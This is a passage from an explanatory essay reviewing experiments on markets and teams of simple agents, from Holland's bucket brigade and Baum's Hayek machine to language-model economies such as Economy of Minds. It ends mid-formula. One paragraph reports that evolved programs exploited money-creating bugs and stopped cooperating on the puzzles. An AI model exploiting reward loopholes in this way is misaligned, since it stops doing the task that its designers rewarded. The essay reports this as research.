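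Although the specialists were no cleverer than the others, this is weaker support for Smith than it seems, because the gain must have come mainly from how the agents traded. The agents couldn't move, so in the landscape with separate fields an agent on a food field could gather only food, whether or not it was a specialist. Jaffé wrote the trading rules so that unspecialised agents sold whatever they had most of to anyone who would take it, whereas farmers sold only food and miners only minerals. Prices contributed nothing, because he had deliberately simplified the model until fixed and free prices gave the same result.

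### Learning what to use as money

Simple agents can sometimes discover a useful way of trading that nobody programmed into them. Marimon, McGrattan and Sargent (1990), in *Money as a Medium of Exchange in an Economy with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, tested whether programs would learn to use money. Each agent could store one unit of one good and met a random partner in every round. There were three types of agent, with 50 of each, and none made the good it wanted. If we call the goods salt, cloth and stone, the agents that wanted salt made cloth, those that wanted cloth made stone, and those that wanted stone made salt.

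No two types could satisfy each other by a direct swap, so someone had to accept a good they didn't want and trade it later. Salt was the cheapest to store. In the simplest equilibrium, agents who want cloth trade their stone for salt and then the salt for cloth, so salt serves as money.

The agents did not know what they liked or what storage cost, and could learn only from experience. Each type of agent had a list of rules such as "if you hold salt and your partner holds stone, offer to trade". When several rules applied, the agent followed the one with the highest score. Part of that rule's score then went to the rule used before it, so the reward for getting cloth could raise the score of the earlier rule for accepting salt.

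When the agents started with every possible rule, they learned quickly. Theory predicts that agents who want cloth will hold salt half the time, and after 1,000 rounds they held it 50.6% of the time. In a harder version, the agents started with random rules and bred new ones from those that worked. The figure was moving toward the predicted half, but was only about 32% after 2,000 rounds.

Marimon, McGrattan and Sargent then added tokens that cost nothing to store and were of no use to anyone, and the agents learned to accept these too. This was a real discovery for such small programs, although the experimenters had handed out the tokens and forbidden the agents to consume them. The agents' trading matched the theory well, but the distribution of tokens among them matched it less closely after 1,250 rounds than after 750.

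The method failed when a less obvious strategy was best. In one version, the good that each agent wanted was worth five times as much to it. Patient agents who wanted salt should then have accepted stone for their cloth, because stone would get them salt sooner, even though it cost 20 times as much to store as cloth. They learned to accept stone but then consumed it at once, which gave them no benefit, and went back to making cloth. The rule for when to consume was too general to distinguish between stone and salt, so the trading rules never adjusted to stone's value as a way to get salt. In theory, these agents would hold stone about 29% of the time, but they never held it. Marimon, McGrattan and Sargent blamed a lack of experimentation, which had let the agents settle into a poor habit early.

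This is better evidence than random trading that simple components can learn to coordinate, but the problem was very small. An agent could face nine situations when deciding whether to trade and three when deciding whether to consume. With two choices in each situation, each type of agent had only 2¹² = 4,096 possible strategies. The agents learned to use something as money, but they couldn't have invented a lighter good or a warehouse.

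### Groups of people

Researchers have also studied groups of people, who are much more capable components, to learn whether a group's ability depends mainly on its members or on how they work together. The best-known study is *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), by Anita Woolley, Christopher Chabris and colleagues. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single general factor. Woolley and her colleagues looked for a similar factor in groups.

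Two studies tested 699 people, the first in 40 groups of three and the second in 152 groups of two to five. The groups solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements and negotiated over limited resources. In the first study, one factor accounted for 43% of the variation in the groups' scores. This factor had a correlation of 0.52 with how well the groups later played draughts against a computer, compared with 0.18 for the members' average intelligence.

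Across both studies, the group factor correlated at 0.15 with the members' average intelligence, which accounts for about 2% of the variation, and at 0.19 with the intelligence of the cleverest member. Groups did better if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26), and worse if a few people did most of the talking (−0.41).

Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) reanalysed these results together with later data and thought the evidence for a general group factor was weak. One of their concerns was that a few groups may have put in little effort and done badly on every task, which could make the tasks look related even if no common ability connected them. *Smart groups of smart people*, by Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017), reports new experiments with 312 people. They found that individual intelligence explained about 80% of the differences between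 groups, and they didn't find the expected benefit from taking turns evenly.

*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), by Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues, is the largest analysis and supports the original view. The researchers combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found a general factor, and concluded that how a group collaborates predicts it better than the skill of individual members does. This is good evidence that some groups are better than others across a range of tasks, though some of the same researchers also did the 2010 study. The contribution of individual intelligence is less certain, with estimates ranging from about 2% to 80%.

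Even a weak correlation with intelligence wouldn't show that the ability of the parts is unimportant, because these studies cover only a small range of ability. If individual scores have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the averages of randomly formed groups of three have a standard deviation of 15/√3, or about 8.7, so about two-thirds of groups would average between 91 and 109. Differences this small may matter less than whether people listen to each other, but everyone in these groups could already understand the instructions, explain an idea and notice when a partner was confused. The 2010 study also measured how evenly people chose to speak, rather than assigning groups different rules of conversation, so groups that found the tasks easy may have found it easier to share the talking.

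## Experiments with economies of small programs

Small computer programs are far simpler components than the people in group studies. Starting around 1980, several researchers gave small programs a task, rewarded them for success and let them pay each other. Unlike Gode and Sunder's random traders, these programs had to learn the value of things from the rewards.

### Passing reward back along a chain

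The computer scientist John Holland is best known for the genetic algorithm, which breeds solutions by copying, combining and mutating the better ones. He also built a learning system out of "if this, then that" rules. According to *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (Bull, 2014), Holland and Judith Reitman ran the earliest version in 1978 on a maze with seven locations. Each rule, or classifier, has a condition made of 0s, 1s and wildcards, written #, so 1#1 matches both 111 and 101. The rules are very simple components. Each one only checks whether some digits match and, if they do, posts a message, which may trigger another rule or move the system.

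In 1980 Holland added payments between the rules. He named the method the bucket brigade, after the line of people who pass buckets of water to a fire, and explained it in a paper for the *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Genetic Algorithms and Their Applications*, edited by Grefenstette (1985). Each rule has a strength, which works like money. All the rules whose conditions match the situation make bids:

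bid = *c* × specificity × strength

Specificity is the number of digits the condition fixes, and *c* is a constant well below 1. The highest bidders act and pay their bids to the rules whose messages triggered them. When a reward arrives from outside, the rules active at that moment share it.

Suppose a robot has to open a drawer (rule A), take out a key (rule B) and unlock a box (rule C), and earns 50 when the box opens. Each rule starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of its strength. A's payment leaves the system because no rule acted before A to receive it.

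| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After 1 run | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| After 2 runs | 100 | 104 | 176 |
| After 3 runs | 100.4 | 111.2 | 208.4 |
| After 20 runs | 229 | 343 | 451 |
| In the long run | 500 | 500 | 500 |

On the first run, C pays B 10 and earns 50. B pays A 10, so it gains nothing. On the second run, C is richer and bids 14, so B gains 4. On the third run, B can bid 10.4, so A makes its first gain, 0.4, for opening the drawer. Eventually every rule bids 50 and receives 50, including A for opening the drawer, and the strengths stop changing.

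The method also discourages some kinds of cheating. A rule might post the message that triggers C without fetching the key. C then usually can't act, because its other condition is about the key, so the first rule has paid its bid and gets nothing back. But the method is slow, since a reward takes about *n* runs to reach a rule *n* steps earlier. Holland's remedy was a general rule that stays active throughout a long activity, such as going home. It collects a share of the reward at the end, and the next time the activity occurs, it pays the rule that started it.

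In the same volume edited by Grefenstette, the engineer David Goldberg describes a classifier system that began with random rules and learned to run a simulated gas pipeline in normal summer and winter conditions and to detect leaks with increasing accuracy. But Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, cite a 1989 review as evidence that classifier systems rarely kept chains of more than a few rules stable.

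Bull says that Holland's full design was complicated, that researchers struggled to make it perform as he had hoped, and that interest waned. Interest revived after 1995, when Stewart Wilson introduced a version that rates a rule only by how accurately it predicts the consequences of acting. Such systems solve several well-known test problems perfectly and have done well in data mining. Their success is evidence against measuring a rule's worth by its earnings, although passing reward backward remained a standard technique in machine learning.

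### Markets inside computers

Holland's economy was a learning method for one program. In 1988, Miller and Drexler proposed running whole computer systems as markets, which they called "agoric" after the Greek word for a marketplace. The owners of processor time and storage would charge programs for using them. The programs would pass these costs on to whoever they served and could add a royalty. A program would be adding value if its product sold for more than its inputs cost, which takes only one comparison to check.

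Miller and Drexler acknowledged that human markets rest on intelligent participants. This doesn't prove that simple programs can't trade, they wrote, but it means that the case for agoric systems "cannot rest on analogy alone". Their point is very close to the factor-isolation objection, although they were two of the strongest supporters of software markets. They concluded that someone had to find out how much competence a trader needs. As a start, they pointed to laboratory auctions in which people traded abstract tokens and could communicate only through bids and acceptances.

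Miller and Drexler also expected very small programs to be bad traders because, for a small enough job, negotiating and keeping accounts would use more computing time than they saved. They therefore expected simple programs to join together in "firms" with little internal trade, much as Simon's Martian would have predicted. Their companion paper, *Comparative Ecology* (1988), considered which kind of competition would be best for evolving programs more capable than any that people could design directly. It compared markets with biological ecosystems and with Eurisko, a program that tried to discover its own rules of thumb.

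### The Hayek machine

Baum took the idea of payments from Holland and the idea of strict ownership from Miller and Drexler. In his Hayek machine, only one program at a time owns the "world", which is the puzzle the system is trying to solve. In the version that Baum built with Igor Durdanovic, each round works as follows:

1. Every program tries out its actions on a copy of the puzzle and puts a value on the result. It bids that amount, or all its money if it has less.
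2. The highest bidder buys the puzzle and pays its bid to the program that won the previous auction.
3. The winner carries out its actions and keeps any reward. The puzzle then goes up for sale again.
4. A program with more than ten times a fixed starting sum creates a mutated copy of itself. It gives the copy the starting sum and later takes about a tenth of the copy's profits.
5. Every program pays a tiny tax on the computing it uses. If its money falls below the starting sum, it dies and whatever is left goes to its creator.

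If program *i* bids *bᵢ* and collects a reward *rᵢ*, its profit is

*rᵢ* + *bᵢ*₊₁ − *bᵢ*

where *bᵢ*₊₁ is the next winner's bid. When we add up the profits along a whole chain, each payment between programs appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they all cancel. Before tax, the programs together gain the total reward minus the opening bid, which nobody inside the system receives. They can therefore only get richer as a group by solving puzzles.

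Baum and Durdanovic give the bids from a real solution of Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid until a marked car can leave. The winning bids in five successive auctions were 6.75, 7.37, 9.21, 13.74 and 13.85, and the reward was 13. The programs that won the first three auctions gained 0.62, 1.84 and 4.53. One program won the last two and lost 0.74 because it slightly overestimated the reward, but it was making money on other puzzles. The bids rose as the solution got closer, which fits Baum's 1996 expectation that the price of using a program would become an estimate of the reward that would follow.

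### Why money and property need rules

Baum required that no payment create or destroy money. A hypothetical pair of programs shows why. They take turns, one moving a block to the right and the other moving it back, and each bids 10. If payments are exact, the same 10 passes back and forth, and the pair lose their opening bid when time runs out. But if a bug adds 1 to every payment between them, after 40 moves they have gained 39 from the bug and lost 10 on the opening bid. They are 29 richer even though the block is back where it started, and they can then produce offspring that do the same.

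Losing money along the way is just as harmful. If 5% of each payment disappeared, a reward of 100 would be worth only about 0.6 to a program that had acted 100 steps earlier. Programs that make the early moves would go bankrupt, even if their moves were necessary to solve the puzzle.

Baum's other requirement was that everything should have an owner who can refuse to sell. Suppose program C can finish a puzzle for a reward of 60, but program F acts at the same moment and its clumsy move cuts the reward to 40. If active programs share rewards equally, as in Holland's system, F earns 20 for doing harm. In the Hayek machine, F has to buy the puzzle before acting on it. If C bids 55, F must pay more than 55 to earn 40, so it loses money.

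Both kinds of failure occurred in practice. Bugs created money more than once, and Baum and Durdanovic report that each time the programs learned to exploit the bug and stopped cooperating on the puzzles. When the tax was too high, the economy collapsed into more or less random programs. *Compuchemical Economies* (Somers, 2010) quotes Baum's later warning that "an evolutionary program will always discover any loophole to earn money more simply".

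To test property rights, Baum and Durdanovic replaced the auction with a lottery in which a program's chance of winning was proportional to its bid. An owner could no longer keep the puzzle by outbidding everyone else. The system never solved a stacking problem with more than six blocks, compared with 200 under the auction. The programs' language and tasks stayed the same, so only the rule of sale changed. However, the lottery also made it much harder for good programs to act. If a thousand programs bid similar amounts, the best will win about one draw in a thousand. The result shows that the auction is essential, but it is weaker evidence that property rights are the reason.

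In the abstract reproduced by the Emergent Epistemology Salon, Baum compares his theorem about these rules to the first welfare theorem. Baum's theorem has a similar weakness, since it assumes that programs accept only profitable deals. If they do, a new program can earn money only by increasing what the whole system earns from the world. But the programs start as random code, which makes bad deals. Baum and Durdanovic relied on bankruptcy to remove the programs that behaved irrationally, but they had to test by experiment whether enough good ones would replace them.

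### Copying a stack of blocks

Their main test was a version of Blocks World, a standard family of stacking problems. There are four stacks of coloured blocks. The leftmost is a pattern that the learner can't touch, and the other three contain the same blocks in random order. The learner must copy the pattern onto the second stack, moving one block at a time from the top of a stack, and then declare that it has finished. A correct copy of a pattern *n* blocks high earns *n*, and anything else earns nothing. With three colours there are 3²⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁵, patterns of 200 blocks, so the system can't memorise answers and has to learn a method.

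After a week on an ordinary computer of the time, the best run solved almost all problems with 100-block patterns and nearly 90% of those with 200-block patterns. On a large problem, hundreds of programs acted in turn, each making tens of moves, and the reward came only at the end.

The successful economy had over a thousand programs, and Baum and Durdanovic could recognise three types. "Cleaners" removed wrong blocks from the copy. "Stackers", by far the most common, shuffled blocks between stacks and tried to add correct ones to the copy. "Closers" signalled that the job was done. Nearly all the programs bid according to how many correct blocks they would leave. If the copy had 12 correct blocks and a thousand stackers each tried a different shuffle, the one that would leave 14 outbid those that would leave 13. The method failed when the next block was buried so deep that no program could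 uncover it in one turn.

The best of the other learning methods that Baum and Durdanovic tried, a neural network trained to judge positions, got no further than eight blocks. Like the Hayek machine, it was given a function, NumCorrect, that counts the correct blocks in the copy. Without that function, the network managed four blocks and the Hayek machine about 50, so the gap was large with or without it. By 1998 a planning program written by people could solve a related problem with 100 blocks in 11 minutes, though it was told the goal and all the blocks started on the table. A person can also write a short program that solves every problem of the kind Baum and Durdanovic used.

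The most useful comparison for the claim about simple parts is with genetic programming, which breeds single programs and has no market. Baum and Durdanovic used the same programming language for both methods. The best single program solved 70% of problems with three blocks and 30% of those with four. For this one task, then, we can measure how well small programs do without a market. They could handle three or four blocks alone, and dozens or hundreds when they bought and sold the right to act.

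Part of the gain probably came from search. Each program could try its whole sequence of moves on a perfect copy of the puzzle before bidding, so every auction compared about a thousand possible outcomes. The neural network could compare only the results of single moves. People in an economy can't search this way, because a manufacturer can't simulate next year exactly before deciding whether to build a factory.

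### What Baum and Durdanovic supplied

The programs began as random code, but the code came from a small set of instructions that suited the task. They could look at the colour of a block, pick one up, put one down, repeat an action, compare two things or say "done". The language also stopped them from making meaningless comparisons, such as between a colour and a number. Baum and Durdanovic changed some of these choices, and the results show how much depended on them:

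| Supplied by hand | What happened when it changed |
|---|---|
| The programming language | An assembler-like language was ineffective. A language of rules that rewrite strings of symbols produced a solver for stacks of any height. |
| NumCorrect, which counts the correct blocks | Without it, the limit fell from about 200 blocks to about 50. |
| An instruction that picks one of two pieces of code at random | Adding it let the programs discover NumCorrect for themselves, but they ran perhaps 100 times slower and reached only 20 blocks in a week. |
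| Reward for partial progress | An earlier version needed it to solve large problems. The version that reached 200 blocks did not. |
| Training that starts with one block and gets harder | No comparison reported. |
| The tax on computing | Taxes of more than about a hundred-thousandth of a unit per instruction kept the economy from starting. |

Baum and Durdanovic's random instruction helped because it broke a big discovery into smaller ones, much as the clicks in Simon's safe let someone find the combination one dial at a time. Without it, the programs found a rough version of NumCorrect that compared two stacks block by block but did not check whether both had run out. Getting from the rough version to the exact one took several changes at once, and a program with only some of them earned less. With the random instruction, a program could run the new code half the time and the old code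 otherwise, and a later mutation could make the better choice permanent.

The early version needed partial rewards because its bidding was flawed. Its programs used bids both to get priority and to state a value. A program that should act first in an emergency needs a high bid. If ordinary programs with low bids follow it, it might pay 50 for the puzzle and sell it for 10, and it will soon go bankrupt however useful it is. Many solutions that a person could write in such a language would therefore bankrupt themselves in a market. In the later version, a program could bid differently in different positions, which helped it estimate what a position was worth.

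### Cubes and cars

Rubik's cube was harder. In one experiment, the system learned to restore 80% of cubes scrambled with 20 quarter-turns and 40% of those scrambled with 30. In another, which started with fully scrambled cubes and rewarded partial progress, it put about ten of the small cubes in place and then stopped improving. Baum and Durdanovic say this is further than many people get. They think it stopped because each new step required a longer sequence of moves that didn't undo earlier work, and the chance of finding such a sequence at random falls exponentially with its length.

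In Rush Hour, the system solved 15 of the 40 commercial puzzles across all runs, and nine at once in its best run. Two to five programs usually cooperated on a solution. Baum and Durdanovic trained the system on easier versions with some of the cars removed, and put the cars back as it improved. Single programs bred with the same instructions and similar training solved none of the full puzzles.

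They also tried to let the economy improve how it produced programs. Special creation programs wrote or modified others, and earned a share of the profits if their products did well. This did 30% to 50% better than a control in which the system replaced their products with random mutations, so the creation programs had learned something useful. But they took so much computing time that the whole system did no better than the simpler one.

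### A second laboratory

In 2001, Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber, working in Switzerland, rebuilt the latest Hayek machine. In *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, they called it "rather difficult to reproduce" and wrote that keeping it stable seemed to be an art. They first gave it the five rules that Baum and Durdanovic's economy had evolved for stacks of any height. With these rules, it worked reliably and was building stacks of 30 within 1,000 problems. When they let programs have offspring, without any mutations, progress became much slower. They thought newborn programs disrupted the solution by always winning their auctions.

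Starting from scratch, their system usually reached five blocks and got no further. They had made some changes, such as giving a fixed reward instead of a larger one for a taller stack, so the result doesn't cleanly refute the original. But it does separate two abilities that the original success had combined. A market of simple rules could carry out a good solution once it had one, but finding that solution depended on details that another competent group couldn't get right.

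Kwee and colleagues had more success when they added a memory. They compare the problem to following directions to turn left at one traffic light and right at the next. A driver who sees only the current light can't know which way to turn. In their maze, the system started on the left or the right and had to reach food in the middle. Two positions on the way looked identical but required opposite moves. They gave the programs a single bit that any of them could read or change. After about 1,000 attempts, the programs had learned to set the bit before reaching the confusing positions. By then the economy, which had once had a thousand or more programs, used only eight. One of the eight was unnecessary, because another program's condition was too specific.

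### Why the method did not spread

Some of the reasons are documented. The results were difficult to reproduce, and Baum and Durdanovic themselves identified search as a problem. Dividing a task among many programs makes each program shorter, but someone or something still has to find them. On Rubik's cube, the next program needed was too long to find.

Baum later gave up on letting an economy build everything. In *Project to Build Programs that Understand*, a short 2009 paper for a conference on artificial general intelligence, he called purely automatic attempts to simulate evolution "hopeless" because natural evolution had tested some 10⁴⁴ creatures. He thought writing an intelligent program by hand was hopeless too. His new plan was for people to choose small subproblems, use a Hayek machine or something like it to find a module for each, and then build larger programs from the modules.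 People would provide the guidance he no longer expected from mutation and bankruptcy.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, who want to revive market-based learning, similarly say its main weakness is that searching blindly through large numbers of simple programs is less efficient than backpropagation, the usual method of training neural networks. Backpropagation calculates whether a small increase in each adjustable number in a network would make the result better or worse. A market of programs improves only through bankruptcies and random mutations, and it has to store many more programs than it ends up using.

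The bucket brigade and backpropagation are more closely related than they look. A program that turns a kilogram of iron into 200 nails, each worth one cent, can pay up to $2 for the iron. A program that makes iron from ore can then work out what the ore is worth in the same way. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show that, once the structure of a market is fixed, passing prices back through it like this is the same calculation as backpropagation. Neural networks therefore kept something like the bucket brigade's backward flow of value, without the auctions.

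They propose letting programs own separate goods. In the Hayek machine, a program has to buy the entire puzzle to move one block, so only one can act at a time, and each has to value everything. With separate goods, many programs could work at once, and each would need to value only what it uses. They haven't shown that this works better in practice, and they say the field most needs precise theorems about when such markets learn well. They cite a 2020 result that an auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid has an equilibrium that gives the best possible overall behaviour. But a system may never reach that equilibrium. They also suggest building the market out of language models, which Qi and colleagues have since done by extending Baum's design.

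Other explanations are guesses. The method may have suffered because so few groups worked on it, and neural networks may have attracted the researchers and money that could have fixed these problems. Neural network arithmetic also suits modern chips better than thousands of small, irregular programs do. Lack of computing power is a less convincing explanation, since a week's work for a 1990s computer takes very little time today. Faster machines would have made up for the hundredfold slowdown in Blocks World, but not for a search that gets exponentially harder with each step.

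These experiments are still the best evidence that market rules can make simple programs much more capable, because Baum and Durdanovic measured the programs both with a market and without one. The resulting abilities were narrow. An economy that had learned to copy stacks couldn't do anything with a Rubik's cube, and Baum and Durdanovic left the transfer of knowledge between such problems to future work. They wrote new instructions for each puzzle. When they noticed that their programs couldn't represent the small cubes that make up a Rubik's cube, they added the concept by hand.

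## Experiments with economies and teams of language models

Language models can take on a new puzzle without anyone writing new instructions for it, which Baum and Durdanovic's programs couldn't do. They also consist of very simple parts. Each unit in a neural network takes some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and puts the sum through a fixed function:

*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

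A network with billions of weights can translate a letter or write a program, though no single unit in it could do either, even with more time. The network can also do many other things that nobody designed it to do.

### Training without a market

The network gets these abilities from training. It reads a passage and predicts what comes next, and the training program uses backpropagation to move every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error *E*:

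new *w* = *w* − *η* × ∂*E*/∂*w*

Here *η* is a small step size. The program repeats this update over an enormous amount of text, and companies then train the model further on practice tasks and people's ratings. All the weights change together. The calculation resembles passing prices back through a market, but no unit makes a bid, owns anything or goes bankrupt.

This is the strongest evidence so far for something close to the sufficiency claim, though it doesn't depend on the analogy with economies. The parts are very simple, the rule for changing them fits on one line, and the result can handle new problems in many domains. However, people chose the structure of the network, and the training text contains much of what earlier people had worked out, roughly as Hillis expected. So a short rule can turn simple parts into a broadly capable system if there is a vast supply of human knowledge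 to learn from.

It also means that an economy of language models starts with components that are already capable. Experiments with such an economy can test whether prices and payments help the models work together, which bears on the copying claim, but they can't show that a market would make simple parts intelligent.

### How Economy of Minds works

The most direct attempt to revive Baum's approach is Economy of Minds, which Qi and colleagues built in 2026. All the agents in one population use the same language model, and its weights never change. The agents differ only in their prompts (the written instructions they give the model), their bids and their wealth. The economy works like this:

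1. Each agent has a wake-up condition, such as "act if there is a plan but nobody has carried out the next step". The model reads the current state of the task and decides whether the condition holds.
2. Of the agents that wake up, the highest bidder acts. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, or to the "house" if it is the first.
3. When the task ends, the last agent to act collects the reward.
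4. Every agent pays rent from time to time, and those that run out of money leave.
5. The model writes prompts for new agents. Some are slightly altered versions of the richest agents, which Qi and colleagues call exploitation. Others are corrected versions of agents that failed, which they call exploration.

Suppose a planner bids 4, an executor bids 5 and a verifier bids 6, and a right answer earns 10. As in the bucket brigade, but with language models in place of rules, the executor pays its bid to the planner and the verifier pays its bid to the executor. If the answer is right, the planner gains 5 − 4 = 1, the executor gains 6 − 5 = 1 and the verifier gains 10 − 6 = 4. If it is wrong, the verifier loses 6, but the planner and executor still gain 1 each because they have already been paid. A bad planner can therefore make money until the agents that buy from it go bankrupt or stop bidding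 on its work.

Baum and Durdanovic's later programs could change their bids from one position to the next, but an agent in Economy of Minds keeps the bid it gets when it first competes. That bid is set slightly above the highest rival bid, which guarantees every newcomer at least one chance to act. Qi and colleagues also tried letting the model choose bids, giving every agent the same bid, and making bids proportional to wealth, but fixed bids set this way worked best.

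Because the bids are fixed, an agent bids the same amount on an easy algebra problem as on a very hard one. The choice of which agent acts must therefore depend mostly on the wake-up conditions, which the model can apply only if it understands the task. The auction chooses only among agents that have already woken up, and it favours newer agents over the ones they were set to outbid.

Qi and colleagues prove that, in situations that keep recurring, the highest bid among surviving agents approaches the value of the best possible specialist. The theorem assumes that whenever bids are well below that value, the next new agent has some chance of being nearly as good as that specialist. Producing such agents was the hard part for the Hayek machine, which stalled on Rubik's cube because it could not find the next useful program. Economy of Minds has a much better source of new agents, because a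 language model can read what went wrong and suggest a fix.

### Results on five kinds of task

Qi and colleagues compared several other systems with populations of "partial" agents, each restricted in its role, its tools or the length of its answers. The tasks were to solve competition mathematics problems from the MATH collection, answer questions about company accounts and research-level science, design computations for a chip, and write a program that sends data cheaply between cloud providers.

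| Task | Main comparison | Economy of Minds |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B model | 51.9% for one unrestricted agent | 57.0% in the best run |
| Mathematics, Gemma-2-9B model | 44.3% for one unrestricted agent | 45.1% after training |
| Company accounts | 45.0% for one agent with every tool | 60.0% after 30 training tasks |
| Research-level science | 1.8% on average and 5.0% at best, for agents that share experience | 8.5% on average and 20.0% at best |
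| Chip design (energy × time, lower is better) | 43.1 for one unrestricted agent | 39.3 |
| Cloud transfers (cost, lower is better) | 930 for a single evolving program | 673 on average and 657 at best |

The result in mathematics looks less impressive because the 57.0% comes from the best run. The average in the paper's ablation table is 43.9%, eight points below the single agent's 51.9%. The single agent's score is also an officially reported figure rather than the result of a run alongside the economy.

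The population started at 15.9%, so training improved it a great deal. But it started that low largely because Qi and colleagues let each agent write only 64 to 256 tokens at a time. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes.) On average, the economy recovered 28 of the 36 points between the restricted population's starting score and the unrestricted agent's score. Some of this gain probably came from letting agents take turns, since ten agents writing 128 tokens each can together produce 1,280.

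The best scores on science need similar caution, because the test had only 20 questions and Qi and colleagues tested the population several times as it developed. Suppose, for illustration, that they ran ten independent tests and the population's true accuracy was always 8.5%. It would still have about a 59% chance of scoring at least 20% at least once. The averages are therefore more informative than the best scores, although even 8.5% is fewer than two correct answers out of 20.

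Many of the agents' best chip designs kept partial sums in fast memory close to the processor, a known technique that an older, specialised optimiser often missed. The reward depended only on beating the previous record, so it gave no hint to use this technique. But the technique may have appeared in the language model's training data, so the economy may have helped the agents find and apply existing knowledge rather than invent the method.

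### Restricted agents are not simple components

The factor-isolation objection applies to these experiments. A planner limited to writing 128 tokens can still read an algebra problem, understand another agent's mistake and follow instructions it has never seen. Without the length limit that Qi and colleagues imposed, the same model could solve about half of the problems alone, so these agents are narrow, like Read's miner, rather than simple in the strict sense.

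Qi and colleagues also supplied some of the organisation themselves. For mathematics, they began with planners, executors and verifiers. For company accounts, they gave each agent one of four tools. The economy could change the agents' prompts and the order in which they acted, but the researchers had already made checking an answer a separate job from working one out.

The new prompts show how much the economy relies on what the agents can already do. On the science questions, the first executor had four general instructions, such as to keep track of units. After several rewrites, its descendants had eight, including instructions to compare the number of independent equations with the number of unknowns and to substitute the answer back into the original equations. Descendants of the first executor took part in nine of the 11 successful attempts in a training run of 40 attempts. The advice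 is good, but one of Holland's rules couldn't use it, because those rules can only match digits.

In the cloud task, an agent that evaluated new programs at first requested a resource-intensive test after every change. When several tests brought no improvement, the model rewrote the agent's prompt to require quick checks first. This resembles a firm correcting a mistake much more than it resembles a random mutation. Such rewriting makes the economy more practical than Baum's Hayek machine, but it does so by adding an intelligent designer at a step that Baum's machine left to chance.

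Qi and colleagues also added an agent that could use all four finance tools. It multiplied briefly, then fell back to a single copy while the specialists increased. They think its prompt had become too broad, with rules for every kind of financial problem. This is evidence that narrow instructions can beat broad ones in such a market. It doesn't show that a model with narrow abilities can beat one with broad abilities, because the specialists and the generalist used the same model.

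### What the ablations isolate

An ablation is more useful here than a comparison with a different system, because the model, tools and questions stay the same. On the finance test, the full economy averaged 52.5%. The averages after removing one part were:

- without auctions, 48.0%
- without exploitation, 33.5%
- without exploration, 26.0%

The single agent with every tool scored 45.0%, and so did the partial agents before any training. Removing either exploration or exploitation therefore left the population worse on average than it started. An economy may lose useful variety if it only copies its richest agents, and may not keep enough of what works if it only repairs its failures. Removing exploration lowered the score by 26.5 points, or more than five of the 20 test questions, which is fairly convincing evidence that rewriting failed agents matters.

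The evidence for the auction is much weaker, because its 4.5-point advantage amounts to less than one question. Chance can produce much larger differences in experiments of this kind. *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compared three versions of a team on school mathematics problems. The versions were identical in every way that could affect their answers, yet their scores in single runs differed by about 17 percentage points on average. Averages over several runs are more reliable, but a 4.5-point gap is too small to be strong evidence without many more questions.

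In mathematics, Qi and colleagues changed the amounts of money instead. Multiplying the rent by ten lowered the average by 2.1 points, cutting rewards to a fifth lowered it by 4.9, and multiplying them by four lowered it by 3.0. The economy worked fairly well across a wide range of settings, which is encouraging because Kwee and colleagues had trouble keeping theirs stable. But changing the rent can't show whether the payments are necessary.

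To test that, someone could keep the same agents and the same method of rewriting prompts, but choose which agents to rewrite by success rate or at random instead of by wealth. If choosing by wealth did better, the payments would be part of the reason. The cloud task offers a partial comparison, because the rival with a cost of 930 also improved programs by selection without a market, but it differed in too many other ways to settle the question. A group of agents that made repeated attempts without market selection did worse still, with a cost of 999.

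The experiments also did not control for the amount of computing. On the cloud task, Economy of Minds used 30 episodes and its rival used 300 rounds, but each episode contained many steps. If six agents check their wake-up conditions at each of 12 steps, and one agent then acts, an episode would take 12 × 7 = 84 calls to the model, and 30 episodes would take 2,520. The rival took longer to run, but a fair comparison would also count calls and tokens.

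The most important control for the claim about simple parts would be to run the same economy with progressively smaller models, down to ones that couldn't solve the problems alone however long they wrote. If the economy still solved them, organisation would be giving the group an ability that its members lacked. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B are small by current standards, but both could already do much of the mathematics alone.

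### Which tasks suit a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams that did not use markets. It tested nine models on six kinds of task in five arrangements: a single agent, several agents working independently, agents reporting to a coordinator, agents debating as equals, and a coordinator combined with some direct discussion between agents. The tools and prompts stayed the same, and a single agent could take as many steps as a whole team. The study covered 260 combinations rather than 270 because one model was no longer available for two of the tasks.

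| Task | Single agent | Best team | Change with best team | Change with worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

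Using a team reduced performance by 0.3% on average across all tasks and types of team, but results varied widely, for fairly clear reasons. Financial analysis was, in Simon's terms, nearly decomposable. One agent could study company filings while another read the news and a third considered the effect on operations, and a coordinator then combined their findings.

The Minecraft task was not easy to divide. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe and put six blocks on the grid. In one team, the first agent researched the recipe, the second checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and the third did the only necessary work. The messages used up effort that the agents needed for planning. Smith's pin-makers could divide their work because a man can sharpen a piece of wire without knowing how the next man will make the head. When every step depends closely on the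 last, dividing the work may only add communication without saving any effort.

Kim and colleagues also report that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. In their statistical model, the benefit of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236*P*

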